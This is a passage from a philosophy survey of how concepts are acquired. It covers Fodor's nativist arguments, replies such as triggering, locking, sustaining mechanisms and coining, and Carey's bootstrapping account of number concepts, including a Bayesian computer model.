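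Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, is not persuaded that even the confident dancer learns a concept. He imagines seeing a bad-tempered aardvark on television and thinking of an angry aardvark for the first time. He already had ANGRY and AARDVARK and knew how to combine them, so in his view he already had ANGRY AARDVARK. He compares this to understanding a new sentence. Someone who hears for the first time that hedgehogs carry too many fleas to make good household pets understands at once, and it would be odd to say that her English has grown. Likewise, the dancer could already think of any sequence of the moves she knew, and she found out which of these sequences is Maxwell's Rant.

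Cain and his opponents disagree about what it takes to have a complex concept. If having one requires having formed it at some time, the dancer acquires one by learning, and Fodor's 2008 argument fails. If being able to form it is enough, she had the concept all along. But then a child with a few concepts and some rules for combining them has infinitely many complex concepts, including one for every dance anyone will ever make up from steps the child knows. Fodor said in 1981 that complex concepts are innate in this sense, which he called trivial. On this view, his 2008 conclusion would survive, but it would be far less surprising than it sounds and would not depend on any claim about hypothesis testing.

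Cain's reply also requires that concepts be symbols in a language of thought. He accepts that if they are prototypes instead, a person must build each one before she has it and can learn it without testing hypotheses.

### Thinking of a hypothesis by luck

Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, grants that learning is hypothesis testing and that anyone able to think of things as C has the concept C. He objects to Fodor's unstated assumption that a learner who thinks of a hypothesis was able to think of it. People sometimes do by luck what they have no ability to do. Someone may happen to pull ball number 58 from a bag of 10,000 numbered balls without having the ability to pull out that ball. Similarly, a learner might stumble on a hypothesis about C without yet being able to think about C.

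Many cognitive scientists believe that people generate hypotheses partly at random. In a computer model by Tomer Ullman, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum, a learner starts with a random theory, changes a random part of it, and usually keeps the change if the new theory fits the observations better. Deigan imagines a child who learns about magnets this way. At first she divides things into magnets, which attract each other, and everything else. A random change then gives her a theory with a third class, the things that magnets attract but that do not attract one another. She keeps the new theory because it explains why paper clips stick to a magnet but not to each other, and from then on she can think about magnetic things whenever she likes.

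Deigan's reply does not help much with GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. Anyone who has the concepts GREEN and TRIANGULAR can think about green or triangular things as soon as somebody mentions them, without needing luck. The reply is more convincing for MAGNETIC, because the child may have had no way to bring the thought about on purpose. However, the model's rules for introducing new terms and building theories out of them determine which theories the child could ever arrive at. Ullman and his colleagues concede that in one sense the learner must start with access to every concept she needs. Deigan thinks they concede too much, since a person who can produce sentences of English does not already have a representation of each one. Even if he is right, he has not shown that learning adds to expressive power, so Fodor's 1975 conclusion is unaffected.

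### Learning without hypotheses

All three versions also assume that learning a concept has to be hypothesis testing. Learning in general does not have to be, since a person can learn a phone number by repeating it, without first guessing what it might be. Margolis and Laurence describe three ways people could learn complex concepts without forming a hypothesis.

In one of their cases, a person who has only known white swans comes across a black one. She sees that it is a swan and that it is black, and so acquires the concept BLACK SWAN. She could wonder whether BLACK SWAN is the right concept for the bird and look for further evidence, but she doesn't need to.

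In another case, a logic teacher explains that an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and an attentive student acquires the concept VALID ARGUMENT. Rule and Piantadosi teach their readers a concept this way by explaining that *fierljeppen* is a Dutch sport in which people jump onto a pole standing in a canal, climb it as it tips over, and try to land as far away as possible on the other side.

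The remaining case involves automatic association. Suppose a mental mechanism tracks two properties and detects that many things have both while few have only one. It might then form a concept of things that have both, without the person having thought about it.

Margolis and Laurence argue that these are cases of learning because they are so unlike getting a concept from a blow to the head. A person who meets a black swan gets the concept BLACK SWAN from perception, which has the function of gathering information about her surroundings and does so reliably. If a blow to the head gave her the concept, it would be a fluke, and the concept would have no connection with any swans around her. Fodor assumed that a rational learner has to weigh the evidence herself. Margolis and Laurence think it is enough that reliable mechanisms of this kind produce the concept, even if she considers no evidence.

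Cain again replies that nobody in these cases acquires a concept. The person by the lake learns that there are black swans. The student learns what the phrase "valid argument" means, and must have had the concept before, since he could already tell valid arguments from invalid ones. This may be true of logic students, but it is not plausible for *fierljeppen*. Most people who read the description had never distinguished *fierljeppen* from other sports. Cain would have to rely instead on his claim that a person who has the parts of a concept has the concept. As Cain notes, Fodor admitted in 1975 that people can get concepts from explanations without testing hypotheses, but he does not seem to have thought that they get many that way.

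If forming a complex concept counts as acquiring it, these cases and the dancer together defeat the 2008 version, since people can learn complex concepts both with and without hypothesis testing. They do not defeat the 1981 version. In every one of the cases, the learner builds a new concept from concepts she already has, and Fodor argued in 1981 that most word-sized concepts have no parts. Laurence and Margolis show that he could drop hypothesis testing from that argument. Miracles aside, he could say, people either build a concept from primitive ones or have it innately. Most word-sized concepts have no parts, so people cannot have built them and must have them innately. To resist this argument, a critic has to show that these concepts do have parts or explain how somebody could acquire a new primitive concept.

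Fodor's 1975 conclusion also holds in these cases. They undermine the premise his argument depends on, that learning is hypothesis testing. But none of the learners gains any expressive power, because a mind that has BLACK and SWAN could always express BLACK SWAN.

### Neither learned nor innate

In 1981 Fodor inferred that most word-sized concepts are innate from the premise that nobody learns them. In 2005 he told the symposium that the distinction between innate and learned "isn't exhaustive", and mentioned imprinting, in which a newly hatched gosling comes to follow the first moving thing it sees. By 2008 he no longer accepted his 1981 inference and was looking for a way in which experience could help people acquire concepts without learning them. He suggested that a person first learns what typical instances of something are like, and that her brain then "locks" a concept onto the thing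 itself by a process that is not psychological.

This weakens a standard argument on each side of the dispute. Nativists can no longer show that a concept is innate by showing that nobody could have learned it, and the 1981 argument for innate concepts loses its first premise. Empiricists also cannot show that children learn a concept by showing that they need experience to get it. Fodor remarked at the symposium that Descartes, a nativist, knew that an infant locked in a closet would not come out speaking English.

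There are also more ways of acquiring a concept between hypothesis testing and a blow to the head than Fodor allowed. Sterelny, in *Fodor's nativism*, agrees with him that people seldom acquire concepts by confirming definitions, but points out that the experiences that lead to a concept are not arbitrary and that the mind processes them along the way. A child might acquire CAUSE in this way after watching many collisions. Fodor thought that convinced empiricists might take some comfort from the idea that people acquire their concepts without learning them, "but not much".

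## How a concept with no definition could be acquired

Primitive concepts, by definition, can't be built out of other concepts, and Fodor argued that nobody can learn them by guessing and checking either. Yet if most concepts expressed by single words are primitive, children acquire primitive concepts all the time. For example, a child who has never heard of zebras can visit a zoo and, a week later, wonder what zebras eat.

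An account of how someone acquires the concept ZEBRA must first say what it takes to have it. ZEBRA cannot get its meaning from its parts, because it has none. According to Fodor, it represents zebras because zebras reliably activate it. Other things, such as a horse in bad light, sometimes activate it too, but only because zebras do. Zebras would still activate ZEBRA even if people never mistook horses for them. Fodor uses this one-way dependence to explain why the concept represents zebras and not zebras plus badly lit horses.

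On this theory, two people can believe very different things about zebras and still share the concept ZEBRA. Someone acquires it when she comes to have a mental symbol with the right link to zebras. Laurence and Margolis recommend asking what any theory of meaning requires and then how a person could come to meet that requirement. They use Fodor's theory only as an illustration, since every existing theory has serious difficulties, but they find it ironic that his own theory answers his puzzle.

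The main accounts disagree about how the symbol and the link arise.

| Account | What the child experiences | What her mind must already have | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering | A zebra, or whatever else the trigger is | ZEBRA, in a form she cannot yet use | The experience makes ZEBRA available |
| Locking | Several zebras | The ability to learn what typical things are like | She learns a stereotype, and an unknown brain process produces ZEBRA |
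| Sustaining mechanism | One or more zebras | Unused symbols, attention to shape, and a belief in hidden essences | She collects information under a new symbol and uses it to decide what the symbol applies to |
| Coining | A zebra, or somebody talking about zebras | Unused symbols, and concepts with which to describe or point to the kind | She concludes that there is such a kind and assigns it a new symbol |

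### Triggering

Fodor proposed in a 1981 paper that experience triggers concepts that are already in the mind. He allowed that the connection between a trigger and its concept could be "extremely arbitrary". On his account, what a person notices or infers before encountering the trigger does not matter. His advice for getting new ideas was to seek out experience and "keep your fingers crossed".

If triggers are arbitrary, the order in which children acquire concepts should be arbitrary too, apart from the effect of how often they meet each trigger. But children usually acquire DOG before POODLE or ANIMAL. Fodor suggested that the mind has layers, and that concepts in deeper layers become available later. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, considers this little more than a restatement of the problem. He seems to be right, since the suggestion does not explain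 why DOG is in the first layer.

In *Concepts: Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong* (1998), Fodor raised a more serious problem for his own view. People usually get the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs. This would be easy to explain if experience gave them evidence about what the concept applies to, because doorknobs provide that evidence and giraffes do not. But a trigger provides no evidence, so a giraffe might give people DOORKNOB just as well. *Review of Concepts* (Stainton and Viger 2000) uses the example of a kosher dill pickle.

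A nativist could answer that natural selection matched the triggers to the concepts. Weiskopf (2008), in *The origins of concepts*, suggests that triggers evolved where an animal must not miss the evidence or draw the wrong conclusion from it. That might apply to a concept like SNAKE, but doorknobs are too recent for natural selection to have matched a trigger to DOORKNOB. One could also say that a concept refers to whatever originally caused it, so that a concept somebody got from a giraffe would be GIRAFFE. Fodor's theory rules out this answer because it makes a concept's meaning depend on what would activate it, not on its history.

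Fodor's solution is that people get DOORKNOB from doorknobs because having this effect on people is part of what it is to be a doorknob. On his view, something is a doorknob if it has the property that human minds latch on to after experience with typical doorknobs. Similarly, making people laugh is part of what it is for a joke to be funny, so nobody wonders why funny jokes, of all jokes, make people laugh.

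This may be right about doorknobs, which exist only because people open doors, but zebras would be zebras if there had never been any people. Applied to CAUSE, the solution implies that causing is partly a matter of how human minds respond to events. Hume might have welcomed that, but it is hard to believe that the moon did not cause tides until there were minds. Even for doorknobs, Laurence and Margolis see no need for a theory about what doorknobs are. People get DOORKNOB from doorknobs because that is where they collect information about doorknobs.

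Fodor could not say this because he divided the possible processes into rational ones, such as weighing evidence, and brute-causal ones, such as a blow to the head. In *Not rational, but not brutely causal either*, Antony (2020) adds a third type, intelligible-causal processes, and argues that it solves the doorknob problem better than Fodor's own solution does.

The philosopher Fiona Cowie objects that triggering is not an account of acquisition. In *What's Within?* (1999), she identifies two issues that divided the early modern nativists from the empiricists: whether the mind has domain-specific learning mechanisms, and whether anyone could explain in naturalistic terms how people get their concepts. She places Fodor with the nativists on the second issue, because to say that zebras trigger ZEBRA is to say that zebras cause people to have the concept and that psychology has nothing to add.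 But Cowie does not think his nativism is obviously absurd. In *Mad Dog Nativism* (1998), she complains that philosophers left it almost unchallenged for over twenty years without answering the arguments for it, and shows that Fodor can meet several of the objections they did raise.

Her criticism works best against the claim that experience triggers most concepts. A nativist who proposes a particular trigger for a particular concept makes a claim that psychologists can test, for example that seeing one object knock into another triggers CAUSE. Causation has always mattered to animals, so natural selection could have provided both the concept and a suitable trigger. Triggering is therefore more plausible for CAUSE than for ZEBRA. It is least plausible for concepts such as X-RAY and CELL, which, as Weiskopf observes, people acquire only after a good deal of theory and evidence.

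Clear cases of triggering may also be rarer than they seem. Imprinting is a standard example, but Weiskopf reports that young birds look for the object that best fits an inborn template. They favour objects with something like a head and neck, and for a while they can switch to a different one. He concludes that they have an innate idea of what a mother looks like but learn which object is their mother.

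### Locking

In *LOT 2*, Fodor proposed a process called locking, which starts with a stereotype, a statistical summary of typical instances. A child who has seen several doorknobs might record that they are round, about the size of a fist, and attached to doors. The concept DOORKNOB differs from this stereotype because it also applies to a square doorknob lying in a drawer. The child's brain then produces a concept with the right causal link to doorknobs, and Fodor held that this step involves no thinking or computation.

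On this account, people seem to learn their concepts because they do learn the stereotypes, although Fodor thinks the concepts themselves are not learned. The account also partly solves the doorknob problem, because nobody forms a doorknob stereotype from experience with giraffes. But Fodor still has to explain the second step, why the doorknob stereotype leads to DOORKNOB and not to some other concept, and for this he kept his 1998 theory of what doorknobs are.

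Margolis and Laurence argue that Fodor's own principles do not allow anyone to learn a stereotype, because by the reasoning of his 2008 argument a child must have the stereotype before she can learn it. If she can learn it in some other way, Fodor has no reason to deny that she can learn a concept in that way too. He might reply that a child can form a stereotype just by averaging her experiences, because a stereotype is a statistical summary and a concept is not. But he would then have to give up his claim that hypothesis testing is the only kind of learning.

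Differences in concepts between cultures are harder for him to explain. If a process in the brain that has nothing to do with thinking produces concepts, people with the same kind of brain who encounter the same things should end up with the same concepts. But medieval Europeans thought about illness in terms of humours, bodily fluids that had to stay in balance, and few Europeans have these concepts now, though they still encounter illness. People have always watched things fall, but only those who have come across Newton's physics have his concept of GRAVITY.

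Fodor could say that people in different cultures learn different stereotypes. Margolis and Laurence reply that many people have practically the same stereotype for GERBIL and HAMSTER and still have two concepts. They also point to colour words, whose boundaries differ between languages though their best examples are much alike. The colour words may not be decisive, because children who hear different words for the same shades have had different experiences, and a statistical summary could reflect those differences. PURGATORY is a better example. No living person has encountered purgatory, so there are no instances to summarise. People get the concept from sermons and books, which they have to understand first.

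JUSTICE and CAUSE are less extreme, since a child might well have stereotypes for them. Her stereotype of causing could be one thing pushing another. Her brain would have to turn that stereotype into CAUSE rather than PUSH, and Fodor can say only that human brains do this. As Laurence and Margolis note, he has complained elsewhere that appealing to unknown neurological mechanisms explains nothing about the mind.

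### Sustaining mechanisms

Margolis (1998), in *How to Acquire a Concept*, accepts that concepts like ZEBRA are primitive but argues that people can learn them. Something has to maintain the link between ZEBRA and zebras, and he calls this a sustaining mechanism. It usually consists of things the person believes and expects. These beliefs do not define ZEBRA, because someone else's quite different beliefs could maintain the same link.

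He and Laurence later worked out how a child might acquire such a mechanism. At the zoo, she sees a zebra move by itself, or hears an adult use a new noun, and assumes she is looking at an unfamiliar kind of thing. She starts to use a new mental symbol, which does not yet represent anything. Under this symbol she records the zebra's shape first, and then its stripes, movements and sounds. She also assumes that zebras share some hidden essence, unknown to her, that makes them look the way they do. If she later learns that one of the "zebras" is a painted donkey, she stops applying the symbol to it. Since she is disposed to make such corrections, painted donkeys activate the symbol only because zebras do, which is the one-way dependence that Fodor's theory requires.

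Experiments suggest that young children do both of these things. Barbara Landau and her colleagues showed three-year-olds an object, called it a dax, and asked whether other objects were daxes. The children accepted objects of the same shape 95 per cent of the time and objects of a different shape 60 per cent. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman asked four- and five-year-olds to imagine a dog without its blood and bones, and then a dog without its fur. The children were more likely to say that it would no longer be a dog, or could no longer do what dogs do, without its insides. For a container such as a jar, neither change seemed to matter much to them. Children of that age already have hundreds of concepts, so this result does not show that the belief in essences is unlearned or that they had it when they acquired their first animal concepts. Laurence and Margolis cite signs of the belief in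 two-year-olds.

They admit that their account requires a good deal of innate structure, but they still regard it as an account of learning, because the child's experience determines which concept she gets. If she had met a lion, the same innate structure would have given her the concept LION. They also conclude, against Fodor's 1975 argument, that learning can increase expressive power.

In *LOT 2*, Fodor objected that the child learns only a theory about zebras. Learning the theory causes her to have the concept, but it doesn't follow that she learns the concept. He said that the ancient Greeks thought stars were holes in the fabric of the heavens, and even so this theory enabled them to think about stars. Or someone might fall on her head and come away with a theory about the planets, and so with the concept PLANET, without having learned either.

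Margolis and Laurence reply that cases like these are flukes. Fodor claims that it is impossible to learn a concept, so they need only one kind of case in which people do, and accidental acquisition in other cases does not show that there are none. A child who learns about zebras by looking at them does not get ZEBRA by accident, just as someone who meets a black swan does not get BLACK SWAN by accident. This answers Fodor's examples, but not entirely his distinction, because he could say that even this child learns the theory and merely acquires the concept. Whether that disagreement is substantial or only about the word "learn" depends on what learning is.

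Cain grants that people could learn a primitive concept in this way but doubts that children normally do. He objects that there are different kinds of essence. Water is whatever has a certain molecular structure, but he argues that chemistry alone does not make something milk. If intelligent reptiles on a planet without mammals made a liquid in a laboratory that was chemically identical to cow's milk, he thinks it would not be milk, because no animal had produced it to feed its young. Similarly, he takes being a dog to depend partly on a history of domestication, whereas being a rat is purely biological, even though rats have also lived alongside people for a long time.

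A child who assumes only that milk has some essence has not settled which kind it has. Adults seldom tell her, and most of what she hears would fit either answer, since animals depend on both milk and water. Different children should therefore end up with different concepts, although people normally assume that they share MILK and WATER. The strength of this objection depends partly on whether one agrees with Cain about the reptiles' milk. The child may also not have to settle the matter alone, since she could apply her concept to whatever the adults around her would count as milk. Laurence and Margolis similarly mention that some sustaining mechanisms may involve relying on experts.

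The account is harder to extend to abstract concepts. Acts of justice have no typical shape, and people do not usually suppose that they have hidden insides. CAUSE is more difficult still, because assuming that zebras have an essence means assuming that something causes them to look the way they do. A child therefore needs some grasp of causing before she can acquire ZEBRA in this way, so she cannot acquire CAUSE in the same way. This is not a problem for Margolis and Laurence, who are nativists and list causality, norms and morality among the subjects for which people probably have innate concepts. An empiricist who adopts their account of ZEBRA needs a different one for CAUSE.

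The philosopher Ned Block's approach may suit JUSTICE better. In his view, a concept's meaning depends at least partly on its role in reasoning. Someone with the concept AND, for example, is ready to infer "P and Q" from P together with Q, and to infer both P and Q from "P and Q". Block recalled meeting "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" all at once in his first physics course. He learned how they related to one another and how to use them to get the right numbers, without anyone defining them in words he already knew. Perhaps a child acquires JUSTICE in a similar way, together with DESERVE and PUNISH, as she learns that people should not punish anyone who does not deserve it.

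Laurence and Margolis agree that Fodor overlooked this possibility, but they point out that Block needs to say which inferences matter. If all of them do, nobody can acquire one concept without acquiring all concepts at once, and no two people share the concept JUSTICE, because no two people reason in exactly the same way. If only some inferences matter, nobody has managed to say which ones for more than a few concepts outside logic.

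### Coining a new symbol

Weiskopf proposes that people can coin a new concept for something they could previously only describe. Suppose a child watches her father shave. She can think about THE KIND OF THING DADDY USES ON HIS FACE EVERY MORNING, and she decides that there is such a kind. She then introduces a new mental symbol, RAZOR, for whatever fits the description. Detectives do something similar when they give an unknown murderer a name like "Jack the Ripper". The description fixes what the symbol refers to, and the child can later forget the description without losing the concept.

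People benefit from coining because descriptions are unreliable. VODKA and MARY'S FAVOURITE DRINK may pick out the same drink today, but they will not if Mary gives up alcohol. Weiskopf denies that coining is a kind of triggering, since people must have some reason to think they have come across a category worth representing, and they do not coin a concept for every odd-shaped cloud.

Other people's words can provide such a reason. An adult calls several very different objects "blickets", and a child who trusts the adult concludes that they must have something important in common. She introduces the symbol BLICKET for whatever that is and starts to look for it. This would explain why preschoolers in studies by Sandra Waxman and Rochel Gelman were better at grouping varied pictures of animals or food after hearing a new noun for them. Words may help even infants. Fei Xu had a toy duck and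 a ball emerge one at a time from behind a screen, which she then removed to reveal only one object. Nine-month-olds seemed to expect two objects if they had heard a different word for each, but not if they had heard the same word twice or a different tone for each. These results suggest that a word prompts children to look for a category, but they do not show that the children lacked the concept beforehand.

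Fodor's 1975 argument threatens this account too. The child could already refer to razors through her description, so the new symbol may only abbreviate a meaning she already had. Weiskopf replies that being a razor is a different property from being what her father uses on his face. If he grows a beard, she can use RAZOR to think that he no longer uses razors. With only her description, she would be thinking that he no longer uses the kind of thing he uses.

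Weiskopf similarly argues that a person who can point to every cat there is could form the concept THIS ONE OR THAT ONE OR THAT ONE, and so on for every cat, and still lack the concept CAT. He therefore measures expressive power by the properties that a mind can represent directly, and coining increases expressive power in this sense. It adds nothing if we count everything that a mind can pick out in any way. A critic could also suppose that the child has words like "actually", so that she can think about the kind of thing her father actually used last week. She could then pick out razors whatever he does later, but she would still have to think about her father to think about razors. So coining does add something to her mind, though only for things that she could already single out.

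Weiskopf argues that a thought process can add to the mind's basic stock of symbols, even though it has to use the symbols already there, as long as it doesn't change the rules for combining them. A mind whose rules allow nouns can add a new noun, but it can't add an adverb unless its rules already allow adverbs. If he is right, coining can produce CAUSE only in a mind that can already represent relations between two things.

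Of these accounts, coining extends most easily to JUSTICE. A child hears her teacher say "fair" about two equal slices of cake, taking turns on the swing, and punishing the boy who actually broke the window. She introduces a symbol for whatever these have in common, though they look nothing alike and she may at first know almost nothing about the property. She now has a concept of fairness if that requires only a symbol with the right reference, but not yet if it also requires some understanding of fairness.

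CAUSE is a harder case, because the descriptions that people use to coin concepts often contain it. In Weiskopf's example, a child thinks about the kind of thing that makes a toy machine light up. He adds that someone who notices properties occurring together will coin a concept only if she thinks they have a common cause. A child without CAUSE could still try to coin a symbol for whatever adults are talking about when they say that one thing "made" another happen. But she would have to work out what they are referring to without the idea that anything makes them say what they say, and it is hard to see how she could.

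## How children come to the concepts of whole numbers

A child cannot abstract SEVEN from how things look or sound, and if she coins a symbol for whatever adults mean by "seven", she still has to find out what they mean. Yet by about the age of four, most middle-class American children can hand over seven toys when asked. Psychologists have studied this development in unusual detail, and it is Carey's main example of learning a new primitive concept.

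Carey thinks, in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, that some primitive concepts are easy to learn. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can form KANGAROO on the spot because she already has a framework for representing new kinds of animal. A two-year-old has no such framework for SEVEN, so she has to build the system of concepts to which it belongs, which takes a year and a half or more.

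### What children have before they can count

Babies can keep track of a few objects at a time. When an adult hides up to three things in a box and lets a baby reach in, she keeps searching until she has found them all. With four or more, she does much worse. Carey and Barner explain this in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations* by supposing that she keeps one mental symbol for each object and has room for only about three. Adults have room for three or four. A baby thinking of three crackers has the symbols CRACKER, CRACKER, CRACKER, but no symbol for three, just as a photograph of three crackers need not have the numeral 3 on it. She can still compare two small groups by pairing off their members.

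Humans also represent larger groups approximately, from birth, and so do rats, pigeons and monkeys. The mental symbol for a group is a quantity that grows with the number of things in it, as if the mind drew a longer line for a larger group. How easily someone can tell two groups apart depends on the ratio of their sizes. Ten dots look different from twenty but not from eleven. Young preschoolers need a ratio of about 3:4 or 4:5 to tell two groups apart.

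Neither system can represent exactly seven things. Seven is too many for the tracking system, and the approximate system represents seven and eight almost alike. The approximate system also has no symbol for exactly one, so it cannot represent adding exactly one.

Grammar helps a little. Before age two, English-speaking children have begun to master the difference between singular and plural, and words such as "some" and "all". Some dialects of Slovenian also have a special form for two things, and children who learn these dialects understand "one" and "two" sooner than children whose dialect lacks it, though both groups get similar practice in counting. But no language has a grammatical form for exactly five things, or for any larger number.

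### The give-a-number task

Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children learn to recite the number words up to about "ten". To find out what they mean by these words, a psychologist puts, for example, ten toy fish in front of a child and asks her for "two fish", then for other numbers, repeating each request several times. The child is a "two-knower" if she usually gives two fish for "two" and seldom gives two for any other number. The second condition rules out children who always hand over two fish.

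Children learn the meanings of the number words slowly and in order. At first, a child asked for "one" fish gives one, but gives a handful when asked for any other number. Seven to nine months later she also gets "two" right, then "three", and sometimes "four". At about three and a half or four, she begins to give the right number for every word she can count to, rather than learning "five" and "six" one at a time. Psychologists then say that she knows the cardinal principle, that the last word of a correct count gives the number of things counted.

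For more than a year, a child can recite "five", and even point to things one by one as she recites, without knowing how many five is. She does know that "five" is a number word. Karen Wynn found that children who did not yet know exactly what "four" meant pointed to a picture with several balloons rather than one with few when she asked for "four balloons", but not when she asked for "blicket balloons". Carey reports that a child who is a two-knower in the give-a-number task is also a two-knower in quite different tasks, such as estimating the size of a group. This makes it unlikely that the children know the larger numbers but misunderstand the task.

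### Carey's bootstrapping

Carey calls the process that leads to SEVEN "Quinean bootstrapping" because she takes the idea from Quine. Pulling yourself up by your own bootstraps is impossible, and Carey (2004), in *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, kept the metaphor partly because she wanted to explain a kind of learning that many people had argued was impossible. For number, the process has four stages.

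1. The child memorises the list "one, two, three, four" and a routine of saying one word for each thing she points to. The words mean no more to her than "a, b, c, d".
2. She gives exact meanings to the first three or four words. She might keep a lasting mental model of two fingers, say, and apply "two" to any group whose members she can pair off with them. The tracking system makes this possible, and its limit explains why she stops at three or four.
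3. She notices that when she counts three things, she ends on "three", the word she would have used for them anyway. This leads her to compare the order of the words with the order of the groups. Moving one word along the list goes with adding one thing to the group.
4. She generalises from "one", "two", "three" and "four" to the rest of her list. Each word applies to groups with one more thing than the groups to which the previous word applies.

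"Seven" now has an exact meaning for her. Carey argues that the child has not defined it in terms of concepts she had as a baby, because the word gets its meaning partly from its place in the count list. The child's mind already conformed to some facts about number without representing them. For example, the tracking system uses one symbol for each object but has no symbol for how many objects there are. The count list gives her symbols for such facts.

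Carey thinks that pupils and scientists learn other abstract concepts in the same way. Pupils can memorise "density equals weight divided by volume" before they distinguish weight from density, then gradually give the formula meaning by working with models, such as boxes containing different numbers of dots. It is less clear how this would work for JUSTICE, because "fair", "deserve" and "punish" are connected but do not form a neat list that a child could match with anything.

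The approximate system plays no part in Carey's four stages. Other psychologists think that it should, and that "seven" first means roughly the amount the approximate system registers for seven things. Carey and Barner describe a test of this idea. Sixty children who had recently begun to count correctly learned to choose the picture with "ten" animals from pairs such as ten and twenty. With new animals in new arrangements, they chose correctly only 52 per cent of the time for ten against twenty and 50 per cent for ten against thirty, no better than guessing. Children of that age can easily see the difference between ten and thirty, so they seem not to have understood "ten" as roughly that amount.

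Carey thinks both early systems are innate, but her explanation of SEVEN relies on the one that tracks objects, which is not specialised for number. An empiricist could therefore accept much of her account of how children learn SEVEN and disagree only about where the ability to track objects comes from.

### A computer model of the jump

Critics complained that bootstrapping was too vague to assess. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman responded in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (2012) with a computer model that learns number words from examples. Each hypothesis in the model is a small program that takes a set of things and returns a number word or no word.

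The model builds these programs from a fixed stock of operations. It can test whether a set has exactly one, two or three members, pick out a member, remove it, and combine or compare sets. It has the logical operations AND, OR, NOT and IF. It can move forwards or backwards along the memorised list of number words and check whether two words are the same. A program can also use itself as one of its steps (recursion). No operation in the stock takes a number and returns the next one. The researchers say these operations need not be innate, as long as children have them when they start to learn number words.

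The model scores each program by Bayes' theorem. The probability of a program *L*, after the learner has heard words *w* in the presence of sets *c*, is proportional to

P(L) × Π P(wᵢ | cᵢ, L)

where Π means that one multiplies together the values for all the examples. P(L) is higher for shorter programs and for programs that reuse the same parts, and there is a penalty for recursion. The other term measures how well the program predicts the words. With ten words on the list, and the model's usual assumption about how often an example pairs a set with the right word, an example contributes 0.775 if the program returns the word that the learner heard, 0.1 if it returns no word, and 0.025 if it returns a different word. A program that returns nothing for large sets therefore does better than one that returns wrong answers.

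The program for a two-knower returns "one" for a single thing, "two" for a pair, and otherwise nothing. The model eventually arrives at this program instead:

λS. (if (singleton? S) "one" (next (L (set-difference S (select S)))))

Here S is the set and L is the program itself. If S has one member, the program returns "one". Otherwise it removes a member, applies itself to the rest, and returns the word that comes after that result on the list. Given three cups, it removes two, one at a time, and gets "one" for the cup that is left. It then moves one word along the list for each cup it removed, to "two" and then "three".

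The model's examples contained number words in about the same proportions as recordings of speech to young children, where "one" is by far the most common. With only a few examples, the most probable program covers just "one". As examples accumulate, the most probable program becomes one that also covers "two", then one that also covers "three", and then the recursive program, which gives all the words up to "ten" their correct meanings at once. After 200 examples, the recursive program is nearly 60,000 times as probable as a program that covers only "one", "two" and "three".

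The model makes the jump because a program gets longer with each number word it handles separately, and the larger numbers come up too rarely to justify the extra length. The recursive program handles all the number words and is not much longer than the two-knower's. This explains why children would learn the first few words one by one and the rest together. It does not explain why they make the jump at three and a half, because the timing depends on the penalty for recursion, which the researchers chose. With no penalty, the model makes the jump soon after learning "one", and with a very large one it spends a long time as a four-knower. A wide range of penalties in between produces roughly the pattern seen in children.

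Carey does not accept this model as a version of her theory. Neither do Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2013) in *Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?*, though they agree that it learns in roughly the way children do. The model only combines operations it already has, so it adds nothing to expressive power in Fodor's sense. Piantadosi and his colleagues accept this, and think new ideas come from such combination. Carey replies that nobody has shown that three-year-olds have all these logical operations. She also finds it unrealistic that the model evaluated some 11,000 programs, although Piantadosi's group intended it to show what an ideal learner would conclude, not how a child searches.

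The two theories make different predictions about a child who hears people use only "one", "two" and "three" for groups of things, but who can recite a longer list. In the model she never learns that counting gives the number of things in a group, because a shorter program explains everything she has heard. If Carey is right, she might learn it, since the analogy needs only the first few words. Keeping larger numbers from a child would be unethical, so Piantadosi and colleagues suggest giving some three-knowers extra examples of larger numbers instead. The model implies that this would help, but an analogy theory may not imply this.

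Irene Pepperberg's work with Alex, an African grey parrot she trained for thirty years, comes close to the missing experiment. Alex learned to use the words "one" to "six" for groups of things, and then for the printed numerals 1 to 6. Next he learned names for the numerals 7 and 8, and that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 bigger than 7. Nobody had used these names for groups in his training. When first shown seven things and asked how many there were, he gave his word for seven. When he later had to find the group of seven or eight among several, he was right 11 times out of 12. He must have worked out the sizes of the groups from the order of the numerals, which is the sort of inference Carey attributes to children. But Alex had never learned to count, so he cannot have made this inference by going through her four stages, and one highly trained bird is weak evidence about how three-year-olds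 learn.

### Do the first few words settle the rest?

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite up to "nine", know exactly what "one", "two" and "three" mean, and have generalised as Carey describes. Fran then learns the usual words, but Jan learns to start again after "nine", so she says "none" for ten cookies, "one" for eleven, and "one" again for twenty-one. This fits the generalisation, because she moves on one word whenever somebody adds a cookie. But her numbers repeat like the hours on a clock, and the whole numbers never do. The generalisation therefore does not give a child the concept of a whole number. Fran gets the right numbers because she also learns how to continue the list, and Rips and his colleagues conclude that bootstrapping takes this knowledge for granted.

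The 2012 model partly answers them. A program for circular numbers is longer than the ordinary recursive one and predicts the wrong words for larger groups, so the model gives it a very low probability. When the researchers changed the examples so that the words started again after "five", the model learned the circular system. Its only built-in bias towards the whole numbers is that circular systems take longer to express. But the model takes the order of the words as given, so it does not explain how children learn that the list never circles back. One child told an interviewer that after "million and ninety-nine" you go back to zero. Piantadosi and colleagues think a similar preference for simplicity could explain how children correct this mistake, since it would be strange if the next word were new fifty times in a row and then not the fifty-first time.

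In her earliest writings, Carey described the four-year-old's generalisation as giving the child her first representations of the whole numbers. She now concedes that it gives exact meanings only for the ten or so words on the child's count list, and that the child learns later that there is no highest number. Fran and Jan agree on everything up to "nine", so their story is a stronger objection to bootstrapping as an account of WHOLE NUMBER than as an account of SEVEN. It still counts against the account of SEVEN, because Jan will eventually use "seven" for seventeen cookies as well. Even the meaning of an early word can therefore depend on how the list continues.

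Rips, Bloomfield and Asmuth (2008), in *From numerical concepts to concepts of number*, questioned whether infants' quantitative abilities lead to the concept of whole numbers. Carey (2008), in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, replied that their alternative seemed different from existing theories only because they had not worked it out, and that some of the theories they criticised were worked-out versions of it.

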